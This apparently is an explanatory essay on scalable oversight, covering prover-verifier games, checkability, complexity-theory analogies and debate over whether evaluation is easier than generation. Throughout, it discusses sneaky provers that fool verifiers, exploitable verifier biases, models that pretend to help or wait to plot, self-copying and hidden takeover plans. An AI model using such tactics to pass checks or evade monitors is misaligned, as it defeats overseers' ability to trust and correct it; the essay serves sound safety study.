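# The argument that checkable outputs let weak overseers keep pace with stronger models

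## Background: checking work that one could not have produced

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors could not have done themselves, or would not have time to read line by line. One proposal is to train strong models to produce answers in a form that a weaker party can check, such as a person with limited time or a smaller model that people have reason to trust. If the proposal works, people can supervise a model more capable than they are, as long as they can recognise good work when the model sets it out properly and reject bad work however well it is presented.

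### Where judgment gives out

Developers need somebody to judge a model's outputs at two stages. In training, people (or models standing in for them) grade outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those that got high grades. After training, somebody has to decide whether to merge the code, sign the contract or believe the proof. The overseer is the person or trusted weaker model that makes that decision.

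An overseer can easily check the work of a weaker model. A teacher marking long division, for example, can do the sum herself and compare. When the model is stronger than the overseer, she can no longer check it this way, and problems begin well before the work becomes incomprehensible. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a language model learning to write long legal contracts. A lawyer could read every passage of one contract, but that would yield only a single grade, and training needs a great many.

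Some work is beyond the overseer's ability to assess, however much effort she spends on it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) discuss Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in the program's favour. They would like models to find solutions of that kind, but not to score well by exploiting a bug in the simulator. Both come as a surprise to the overseer. If she rewards only what resembles her own work, she will miss solutions like Move 37, and if she rewards whatever seems to succeed, she will get exploited bugs. In Go, the final score eventually shows whether a surprising move was good, but a contract has no equivalent score.

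Mistakes of judgment also do more harm in training than in use, where accepting a bad answer leaves the overseer with only that one bad answer. An overseer who grades training outputs and regularly misses a certain kind of error is rewarding that error, so the model will make it more often.

### Provers and verifiers

Researchers often describe this situation as a game between a prover and a verifier. The prover is the stronger model, which gives an answer and an argument for it. The verifier is a weaker human or model that accepts or rejects the answer. The capability gap is how much stronger the prover is than the verifier.

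OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) contains a grade-school problem that can illustrate the terms "prover" and "verifier". Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is he? A model that writes "Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45" acts as a prover, and a small model that reads those two steps and accepts 45 acts as a verifier.

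Completeness means that the verifier accepts the honest prover's correct answers, such as 45 with its two multiplications. Soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect answers, however cleverly the prover argues for them. The same OpenAI page shows two wrong solutions by a prover that was rewarded in training for fooling the verifier. The cruder one has 5 × 9 = 36. In the other, from later in training, Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the 5 in 3 × 5 should be a 3. A verifier that checked only the arithmetic would accept this solution, so it would not be sound.

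Completeness or soundness alone is trivial to achieve, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Checkability means having both for a given prover and verifier. For example, the two-line solution above is checkable for a child who knows the times tables but not for one who doesn't.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, write the definition out. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's verdict on a solution z to a problem x, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. A prover π from a family of models H is checkable by v if two conditions hold:

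- Completeness: for every problem x, the solution π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

The second condition, soundness, is far more demanding than the first, completeness. Completeness concerns one prover, and developers can estimate it by running that prover on many problems. Soundness concerns every prover in the family, including ones that nobody has trained yet, so tests can refute it but cannot establish it. The restriction to H makes soundness slightly less demanding, because the verifier only has to withstand the kind of model people actually take answers from. Kirchner and colleagues, who use neural networks for both the prover and the verifier, settle for approximate versions of the conditions, in which the prover is usually right and the verifier usually accepts its correct solutions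 and is seldom fooled by a limited set of attacks.

Legibility is how easily a human can tell whether a written solution is correct. The two lines about Shawna's father are legible to nearly everyone. An OpenAI model's purported solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a 166-page manuscript at the other extreme. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, but one of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, called it "not written for humans".

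A message from an untrusted prover can still help a verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) illustrates this with a task in which the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not "yes" is true. After training, the prover sends a pair of coordinates and the verifier inspects that spot. If the image has a plus sign, the coordinates point to it. If not, they point to the patch that looks most like one, and the verifier looks there and answers "no". The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, because the message only tells it where to look.

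### Finding and checking: the class NP

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has a precise version of this idea. In one logic puzzle, a host decides which of 50 possible guests to invite. She has 200 conditions, each naming three people, such as "invite Ana, or leave out Ben, or invite Carla." A guest list meets a condition if at least one of the three parts holds, and the host wants a list that meets all 200. Computer scientists call this type of puzzle 3-SAT. Each guest is a yes/no variable, each condition is a clause, and a choice for every variable is an assignment.

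With 50 guests, there are 2^50 possible guest lists, or about 10^15. A computer that tried a million of them a second would need about 36 years to try them all. If somebody hands the host a finished list, she can check it by reading each of the 200 clauses once and looking up its three names. At a few seconds per clause, she finishes all 600 look-ups within half an hour. With 100 guests and 400 clauses, there are 2^100 possible lists and the same computer would need about 40 quadrillion years, while the host's check would take twice as long.

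NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate (here, the guest list) that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The host's check is complete because every good list passes, and sound because every bad list fails at the first clause it breaks. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the list or why. The contrast between 36 years and half an hour illustrates the generation–verification gap, the difference between how hard it is to produce a good answer and how hard it is to recognise one.

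The definition covers only "yes" answers. If no guest list meets all the clauses, nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove it. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a real case of the same asymmetry. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units, which anyone with the data could check by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. So an overseer may be able to check in an afternoon that a model's plan is good, but may not be able to check that it is the best one. Leike and colleagues note a related exception to their premise that evaluating is easier than producing. They write that the premise can fail for yes-or-no questions but holds again once the user also asks for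 an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

### What nobody has proved

Trying every list would take 36 years, but a search can skip many of them. If a clause requires at least one of Ana, Ben and Carla, and the host has already ruled out Ana and Ben, then Carla must be on the list, which eliminates half the remaining possibilities. Programs that use shortcuts like this solve many large puzzles that arise in practice.

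The P versus NP question is whether some method is fast on every such puzzle. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve, not just check, in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved that NP contains any others. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and so that P is not equal to NP. In a 2018 poll by William Gasarch, 88 percent of 124 respondents held this view. A main reason is that nobody has found such a method in decades of searching. The asymmetry between finding and checking is therefore a widely held conjecture.

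Widely held conjectures in this area can turn out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a stronger claim about the same puzzle. It says that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* overstates the hypothesis by explaining it as the claim that one must test nearly every potential solution. With c = 0.4, for example, a 50-variable puzzle would take on the order of a million steps. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, and published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. Anthropic followed with its own paper.

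*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The post's author had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine the work, and Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they warned against treating their participation as certification.

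Even if the proof stands, P versus NP remains open, because the new running time is still far above polynomial. The saving also takes many variables to appear. With logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant factor set to 1, the exponent at 50 variables is slightly above 50, which is no better than trying every list. In November 2026, Anthropic claimed that its model had proved that no efficient circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. That result would point in the other direction, towards a proven gap, but for a different problem. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the model's paper explicitly does not claim to settle P versus NP, and that the proof had been checked in Lean but not by a human mathematician.

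A faster algorithm makes guest lists easier to find, but the host still needs half an hour to check one. An overseer depends more on the work coming with a certificate she can read than on the work being hard to find. The puzzle is an unusually easy case because its clauses define exactly what counts as correct. A passage in a legal contract, however, is correct if competent people judge it so, and no list of such clauses captures that judgment. Complexity theorists represent such a judge as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. An oracle can also represent a database. They call a computation robust if its result does not change when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, and Chen and colleagues rely on this property to extend proofs with a single untrusted prover to some tasks that depend on an oracle.

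### Where the idea comes from

Reading a certificate is the simplest exchange between a prover and a verifier. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced a richer one, the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover before accepting a claim. Many methods of scalable oversight share the underlying intuition. In 2018 Leike and colleagues made it an explicit assumption of their research plan that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In 2021 Anil and colleagues used neural networks as the prover and verifier, which learn their parts by playing against each other. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models and called it checkability training. They rewarded a helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier,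 and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that do. They also found a legibility tax, which is the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be checkable as well as correct.

### A checkable solution is not a record of how the model reasoned

The guest list that satisfies all 200 clauses may come from a clever search, a lucky guess or a copy of last year's list. The host cannot tell which, and she doesn't need to know to invite people. Similarly, a model's written solution may not show how the model found the answer. A model might produce 45 because the problem and its answer were in its training data, and then write two multiplications to go with it. The solution would be correct, legible and easy to check, but it would be a false account of where the number came from.

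Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explainability from legibility. In their usage, the aim of explainability is to describe the prover's reasoning, whether that reasoning is right or wrong. A legible solution is one that a reader can verify, regardless of how the prover reached it. They regard the two as complementary, and either can occur without the other. For example, a prover can faithfully explain the muddled reasoning that led to a wrong answer. They add that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

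A correct proof does not satisfy everyone. The News International reports that Impagliazzo was uneasy about the refutation of his hypothesis and would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs of the result, and Computational Complexity recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand it. These papers make the argument easier to follow, but they do not explain how OpenAI's model found it.

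An overseer therefore has to know whether she is asking about a solution or about the model that wrote it. A good check can tell her whether the solution is right, but a text written to be checked may reveal little about why the model produced it or what the model will produce next time. Developers might even want to keep the model's reasoning separate from the text it submits for checking. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating a model's chain of thought, the working it writes on the way to an answer, from the proof of correctness it gives the verifier, so that the model can reason in whatever way works best for it.

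## The case for training models to produce checkable work

An overseer who only needs a correct proof or a correct contract can leave aside how the model arrived at it. The case for checkable work starts from that limited need and has three premises:

1. Checking a well-presented output stays within the overseer's means as models become more capable.
2. Training can make outputs well presented, whereas testing could only reveal whether they are.
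3. If the check is sound, the overseer can rely on an output that passes it, whatever the motives of the model that wrote it.

The conclusion is that developers should train strong models to produce work that a weaker party can check. People could then use any work that passes the check, even from a model they have no reason to trust.

### Why the argument needs every premise

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, imagine training a language model to work out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. The model answers yes or no for each law. Paying a human expert to read everything seems unreasonably expensive for a single training label. Good presentation might lower the cost. If the model cited the two pages that show a violation, for example, the expert could confirm a "yes" in minutes. But if checking remained too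 expensive however well the model presented its answer, the overseer would have to accept answers unchecked or do without the model, even if the check itself were perfectly sound.

A model's work may be hard to check only because the model didn't write it in a form that allows easy checks. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on checkability training at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, gives an example in his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). A model writes code that works only if a certain number is prime. The model is right about the number but offers no evidence. Leike would reject the code, because a model trying to sneak in a bug could have submitted the same thing. An overseer who follows this rule is safe but loses a lot of good work. Testing would only measure this loss, while training might reduce it, because people can understand statistical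 tests for primality, and a model could learn to supply one with its code.

The hope that training can produce checkable work rests on a game between a prover and a weaker verifier. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes an equilibrium in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the verifier should be able to reliably authenticate the prover's reasoning. In OpenAI's version, developers train the two players in alternating rounds. When the sneaky prover finds a wrong solution that convinces the verifier, the developers add it to the verifier's next batch of training data, so the trick stops working and the prover has to look for another. Experiments are needed to find out how close real training gets to the equilibrium.

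Without a sound check, good presentation could do harm, because a clear and persuasive wrong answer would pass as easily as a right one. The overseer would then have to judge whether the model was honest, which checking was meant to make unnecessary. A sound check, almost by definition, rejects wrong answers no matter who argues for them, but people dispute whether such a check exists for contracts or research plans.

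Checkable work exists in formal mathematics. Leike's essay describes a theorem-proving engine that takes a formal statement and returns a proof or a counterexample, which a separate program checks. The program accepts only proofs that are correct relative to the axioms, so the overseer doesn't need to judge whether the engine is trustworthy.

### Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation

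Leike has defended the premise that checking work takes less effort than producing it in talks and interviews as well as in the essay, usually in the form "evaluation is easier than generation". He thinks the principle holds in many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, people who couldn't build a smartphone can compare two of them, and employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. He also describes how evaluation fails in the market for nutritional supplements, where most buyers can't test products without expensive laboratory equipment and low-quality products often flood the market.

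In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike applies the principle to software. If a model writes an entire code base, people will miss many of its bugs. If a second model points to a line and names an input that makes it misbehave, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than find it unaided. Leike accepts that there are exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than judging whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard.

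The exceptions don't trouble Jan Leike much, because the claim he needs is about academic research, and in particular alignment research, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. He plans to build a model that does alignment research about as well as people do, and to have people evaluate its work. In Daniel Filan's July 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike says that evaluating such research isn't necessarily easy, but that reading a paper and recognising a good idea is much easier than producing the paper.

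Leike's evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees judging the same papers agreed on 77 percent of the decisions to accept or reject. Chance could explain much of that agreement, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 63 percent of the time. Committees that agree can also both be wrong. Leike claims only that the principle seems true for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

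His second argument doesn't depend on conference statistics. Suppose alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce. A person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, because checking the solution would take at least as much work as finding one. Every developer would have to solve alignment separately. The difficulty would apply to research by humans as well as by AI. This is a fair reply to someone who would trust people but not models to do alignment research, but it gives no reason to think that evaluation is easy enough.

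Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation is also weaker than the premise it is meant to support, which is that overseers can keep up with the evaluation. At 12 hours of review for every 1,000 hours of writing, a million hours of research by models would take 12,000 hours to review, or about six years of full-time work for one person. A constant ratio doesn't keep review manageable if the amount or difficulty of the work keeps growing.

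This is why Leike adds AI assistance. If evaluating is easier than generating, a model that helps with evaluation has an easier job than the model it evaluates, and its work should be easier for people to supervise. In the 2023 talk, he arranges tasks in levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks by themselves. For level-two tasks, they need an assistant whose own work is a level-one task. Writing a code base might be a level-two task, because people can't find all the bugs but can confirm each one the assistant points out. If confirming a bug takes a complicated test case, people may need another assistant to find flaws in the test case, and the original task moves up a level.

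He acknowledges that as the levels rise, the assistant does work that nobody can evaluate directly, and it becomes hard to know when to trust it. In 2023 he called this a core open part of the approach. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that people can still read and understand what models produce, but that overseeing models whose actions people no longer understand is still an unsolved problem. His team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear-cut answers, even though its scalable oversight work had focused on them for much of 2025. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks, though he expects to find ways around the difficulty.

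### Small models in place of people

Checkability training is meant to produce work that people can check, but its verifier is a small language model. Kirchner and colleagues give several reasons for this. Developers already use language models to help judge other models' outputs, and this scales better than relying on people alone. Because researchers can choose a model's size, they can also vary how much computing power went into the prover and the verifier to study how legibility depends on the capability gap between them. They couldn't do this with human judges. And when human feedback on advanced systems is scarce, making outputs verifiable by weaker models may still help human readers somewhat.

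In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike adds the practical reason that experiments with small models are much faster to repeat than experiments with people.

Using small models assumes that whatever makes a solution easy for a small model to check also makes it easy for a person to check. There is some reason to expect this, since both may do better with short steps and explicit calculations. But a small model could also learn to rely on cues that mean nothing to a person, such as a phrase that often accompanies correct answers, and the prover would then learn to produce that phrase. Kirchner and colleagues therefore also tested their solutions on people, and present the method as plausible rather than proven.

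### What an accepted answer is worth

Real verifiers make mistakes, so an overseer needs to know how far she can rely on an answer that has passed. That depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of the prover's answers that are correct, a the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfectly sound verifier would have f = 0. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

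pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the prover is right 80 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are correct and 720 of those pass. Of the 200 wrong answers, 20 pass. So 720 of the 740 accepted answers are correct, or about 97 percent.

Now suppose the prover is right just as often, but argues so well for its wrong answers that the verifier accepts 60 percent of them. Then 120 wrong answers pass, and the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to about 86 percent, compared with 80 percent if the overseer accepted everything. The table also includes a prover that is always wrong, perhaps deliberately.

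| Prover, over 1,000 answers | Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, ordinary mistakes | 10% | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| Right 80% of the time, persuasive mistakes | 60% | 720 | 120 | 86% |
| Always wrong, unpersuasive | 10% | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Always wrong, persuasive | 60% | 0 | 600 | 0% |

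If a prover is always wrong, every answer the verifier accepts is wrong. How often the verifier would accept correct answers makes no difference, and only its false-acceptance rate limits the harm. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, it accepts 100 at a rate of 10 percent and 600 at 60 percent.

The same calculation in odds shows where the 97 percent came from. Before the check, the odds that an answer was correct were 4 to 1. Passing the check multiplies the odds by a/f, which is 9 for the ordinary prover, so they become 36 to 1. The starting odds reflect how often the prover is right, so an overseer who relies on them is already trusting it to be right most of the time, and she may have no grounds for that. Guan and colleagues point out that scalable oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the available models can be trusted. If the prover were right only 5 percent of the time and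 f were still 10 percent, about 32 percent of the answers the same verifier accepted would be correct.

The false-acceptance rate depends on the prover as well as the verifier, so an average measured on past answers can mislead. If wrong answers came in ten equally common styles, and the verifier accepted all of those in one style but none in the other nine, a test on ordinary mistakes would give a false-acceptance rate of 10 percent. But a prover that wrote all its wrong answers in the accepted style would get every one of them accepted. Training that rewards acceptance would push the prover towards that style even if it didn't intend to deceive.

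*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that developers judge verifier models by average performance, which can hide systematic failures. For instance, language models that grade other models' answers agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers for their length or position, and a prover could exploit these biases. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a model as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below a limit whatever strategy the prover uses. Soundness has to hold against the worst prover because the overseer doesn't know which prover she faces, and training may select for the worst one.

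The structure of a task can sometimes supply such a limit, which nobody can establish by testing provers one at a time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a model's schedule has any conflicts. She picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If there are 40 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, she has at least a 1 in 40 chance of catching a violation, whatever the model writes.

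A single check like this is weak, but adding checks raises the risk of rejecting a good schedule. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, the organiser must check 36 of the 40 to bring the false-acceptance rate down to 10 percent, even if she makes no mistakes. If she wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of a hundred, and rejects the schedule whenever she sees one, a good schedule will pass all 36 checks only about 70 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, in which each further check makes it more likely that a false claim is caught but also that a true claim is rejected.

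### The output, the reward and the model

An overseer who checks an output might hope to learn that the output is fit to accept, that the check provides a trustworthy reward for training, or that the model itself is safe. Each conclusion needs more support than the one before, but they are easy to confuse. Guan and colleagues first worry that people may no longer be able to verify efficiently whether models' outputs are accurate, then say that people may then be unable to verify that the models behave as intended. They describe the whole problem as one of providing accurate training supervision.

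An overseer can use a model's answer if she has the resources to run the check, the model has presented its work so that the check applies, and wrong answers don't pass. But she learns only about the property she checked. For example, a proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem was worth proving.

A trustworthy training reward requires more, because training changes the prover. A verifier that is reliable on today's model may fail on the same model after a month of training. Soundness against every prover in the model's family would cover this, since training normally keeps the model in its family, but good average performance would not be enough. The verifier also has to accept a fair amount of correct work, because the training algorithm can't learn if every output is rejected. The premises therefore support this conclusion too, provided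 that soundness means soundness against the worst prover that training could produce.

The verifier's verdict depends only on the problem and the solution. Two models that submit the same solutions will get the same verdicts, even if one of them would copy itself to an outside server given the chance. Under this argument, checking is useful because the verdict doesn't depend on the model's motives. For the same reason, a model's record of accepted answers can't show what those motives are, so it doesn't support the conclusion that the model is safe.

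In the interview with Filan, Leike separated training methods from validation methods. Training methods, which include scalable oversight, get a model to do its task well. Validation methods should then check whether the model is really trying to help or only pretending. His main example of validation is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He wanted developers not to train on the validation tests, so that the tests would remain independent evidence.

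By the 2024 talk he was willing to connect the tasks more closely. He made what he called a bold claim: if developers could get models to apply their full abilities to the tasks they are given, they would have largely solved the problem of deception as well, or at least made it much smaller. He offered three arguments:

- Developers use models to grade and monitor other models. If these monitors used their full abilities, and if detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, a model of similar size couldn't get away with much.
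- A model that put all its ability into its task would have none left for plotting. Leike conceded that it might behave well almost always and wait for a rare opportunity, though it would still have to spend some effort on every task deciding whether the moment had come.
- Developers could deliberately train a model to deceive them, find out whether they could catch it, and improve their defences if they couldn't.

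The argument about monitors is the most important, and it needs the additional premise that misconduct is easier to detect than to commit. This doesn't follow from solutions being easier to check than to produce. The monitor also has to see the misconduct, which may not be in any answer the model submits for checking.

In a 2022 essay, Leike suggested a way to manage without proof that a model is safe. He was addressing the worry that a model might learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it later, in situations that training didn't cover. As long as developers have a reward they can trust in the new situation, he argued, they can notice the problem as it happens and retrain the model. He therefore wanted highly capable systems always to have some chance of being supervised, including after release. Under this plan, the overseer can never stop checking, and she must check the model's answers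 and anything else it does that could cause harm. Because retraining can't undo harm, Leike also required that models in high-stakes settings avoid unsafe actions until developers have updated them.

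## The case of those who doubt it

An overseer who must keep checking indefinitely needs checking to be much easier than producing. People who believe checking is that much easier often point to complexity theory, because problems in NP can be hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that this is weak evidence.

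### Halting programs and piles of sand

Solutions to problems in NP are easy to check by definition, even when they are hard to find. An overseer can't conclude from this that a contract or a research plan is also easy to check, because nobody has shown that such tasks resemble the problems in NP.

The post gives an example in which checking is the harder task. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. If a program H could do this, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever", so H would be wrong about D either way.

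A commenter replied that an overseer doesn't have to check every possible program, and compared asking for a program that halts to asking for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile is easy. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the person who asked for it can just request a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a halting program might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one, and they can send it back and ask for another. Another commenter pointed out that a program with no loops or recursive calls always halts, and a reader can quickly see whether a program has any.

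Another example in the comments concerns semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising the result as a semiprime can be very hard for someone who sees only the number. The overseer can avoid this difficulty by asking for the two primes as well. She then needs only to multiply them and test that each is prime, which computers can do quickly.

One commenter argued more generally that checking need never be harder than producing if the verifier may choose what counts as a proof. The verifier can ask for no proof, run the method that produces answers, and see whether it finds an answer. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help an overseer who can't do what the stronger model does.

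The post's author accepted that people can ask for another attempt but doubted that this would work against an adversary, which could look for a program that seems clearly to halt but doesn't. Sending back unclear work makes oversight less complete, because the overseer rejects some correct answers. It makes oversight sound only if the work she finds clear is correct. The halting example shows that easy oversight doesn't follow from P ≠ NP, but it leaves open whether a model can produce wrong work that looks clearly right.

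### Proving that there is no flaw

A guest list that meets all 200 of the host's conditions is a short proof that the conditions are compatible, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that exists whenever they are incompatible. The question "Does every guest list break a condition?" belongs to a class called co-NP, which contains the yes/no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Here, a single list that breaks no condition is such a proof.

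In symbols, let R(x, w) mean that w passes some quick test for x, where w is short. The two kinds of claim are:

- NP: there is a w such that R(x, w).
- co-NP: for every w, R(x, w) is false.

A claim that software has a flaw can be much easier to check than a claim that it has none. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit input, and a flaw is any input that makes it leak a password. Anyone can confirm a reported flaw by running the program once on that input. Confirming that there are no flaws by trying all 2^64 inputs, at a million per second, would take about 585,000 years.

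Most complexity theorists believe that NP and co-NP are different. That conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP, because the two classes would be the same if P were equal to NP. If they differ, some true claims that no flaw exists have no short certificate, however capable the prover is.

Many safety claims have this form. A commenter on the halting post gave the example of checking that a plan contains no hidden message that could end the world. Even when there is no such message, this is hard to confirm by reading the plan. The commenter thought that checking whether a sequence of actions is the first half of a takeover strategy might be harder still, closer to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes many problems about who can force a win in a game, where the answer depends on every reply to every move.

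A claim with no short certificate may still be checkable. In 1990 complexity theorists proved that every problem in PSPACE, which includes all of co-NP, has an interactive proof. But the honest prover may need enormous computing power, and the claim needs an exact mathematical statement, which "this plan is safe" doesn't have.

One reply is to have other models look for flaws, since people can confirm a reported bug more easily than they can find one. A sceptical commenter asked where this would end. People can fix each problem a model reports and have it look again, but they still have no reason to believe the model when it finally reports that everything is fine. That report is good evidence only if the model would probably have found and reported any remaining flaw.

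A more promising reply is to require the prover to build things whose safety has a short proof. Most websites don't let users enter plain HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. They offer a simpler format in which users can't write the dangerous parts. In the software example, a developer could require the program to discard all but ten bits of its input before doing anything else, which would leave only 2^10, or 1,024, cases to test.

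The restriction makes the program easier to check but limits what it can do. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker doubts that explicitly written software can outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Developers would still have to manage the risks of the learned systems they kept. The speaker also warns that a simple loop can turn a tool into an agent if it gets the next action from the tool and carries it out. A proof about the tool alone would not cover the agent.

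Someone also has to define "safe". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor who returns a large piece of C code. He expects that specifying what he wanted precisely enough for verification software would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would be suspicious of the verifier's assumptions. Short safety proofs are therefore most useful where the required property is simple to state and people can do without the designs that lack a proof.

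### Arguments written to convince

A model that can't prove its work is safe could still write an argument for people to read. Leike wants to build a model for alignment research, which he calls a "minimal viable product". One commenter on his proposal argued that fooling people would be easier for such a model than writing a good plan.

The reader imagined every possible ten-page document and picked out those that a human evaluator would consider good alignment proposals. Actually being good is an additional, complicated requirement, and each such requirement greatly reduces the number of documents that qualify. Almost all the convincing proposals would therefore be bad.

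Another reader illustrated the argument with made-up numbers. Of the 2^10000 possible 10,000-bit texts, perhaps 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A random choice among the promising ones would be correct about once in 10^30 tries. More careful review would improve the odds, but not by enough. The reader supposed that five years of study by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did much of the early work on scalable oversight, might reduce the convincing proposals to 2^150. Only about one in 10^15 of those would be correct.

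The reply was that the same argument applies to people, who do produce good research even though most of the convincing documents they could write are bad. The person replying thought that fooling an evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that good work rapidly becomes the easier option when the evaluation is long and informed critics are pointing out holes. They added that if the counting argument gives nearly the same answer however good the evaluator is, it must be missing the considerations that matter.

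The first reader did not think the evaluator's intelligence was one of those considerations. People can observe some of their own reasoning, so they can trust the process that produced a proposal as well as the proposal itself. They can also show that process to colleagues, and a whole train of thought would be harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. A model's reasoning may be very different from a person's, so it might be easier for the model to invent an explanation that people can follow than to reason that way from the start.

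The two readers agreed on where they differed. One thought that the evaluators' skill determines whether people can safely delegate alignment research, while the other thought that skill makes little difference until the evaluators are almost perfect.

The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because neither people nor models choose at random from all convincing documents. The outcome depends on how much effort a model needs to find a convincing wrong argument and how much it needs to find a right one, and the evaluator's skill can change both. But this objection does not affect the point about reasoning. If people judge a written argument partly by whether it resembles how a competent person would reach the conclusion, a model that reaches its conclusions differently has to show them something other than its actual reasoning.

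Leike also commented. Although he generally defended evaluation, he thought people on their own would probably accept some bad alignment proposals. He was more optimistic about people with AI assistants.

This plan needs people to recognise a flaw once an assistant has pointed it out. The halting post questions whether they always can. It argues that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they couldn't recognise, so seeing few examples is little evidence that such flaws are rare. It also cites the unreliability of juries, who hear lawyers point out the problems in each other's cases, although one commenter noted that juries can go wrong for other reasons. Another commenter offered some encouraging evidence from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful. This commenter looked at some entries and found that laypeople could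 recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody had pointed them out.

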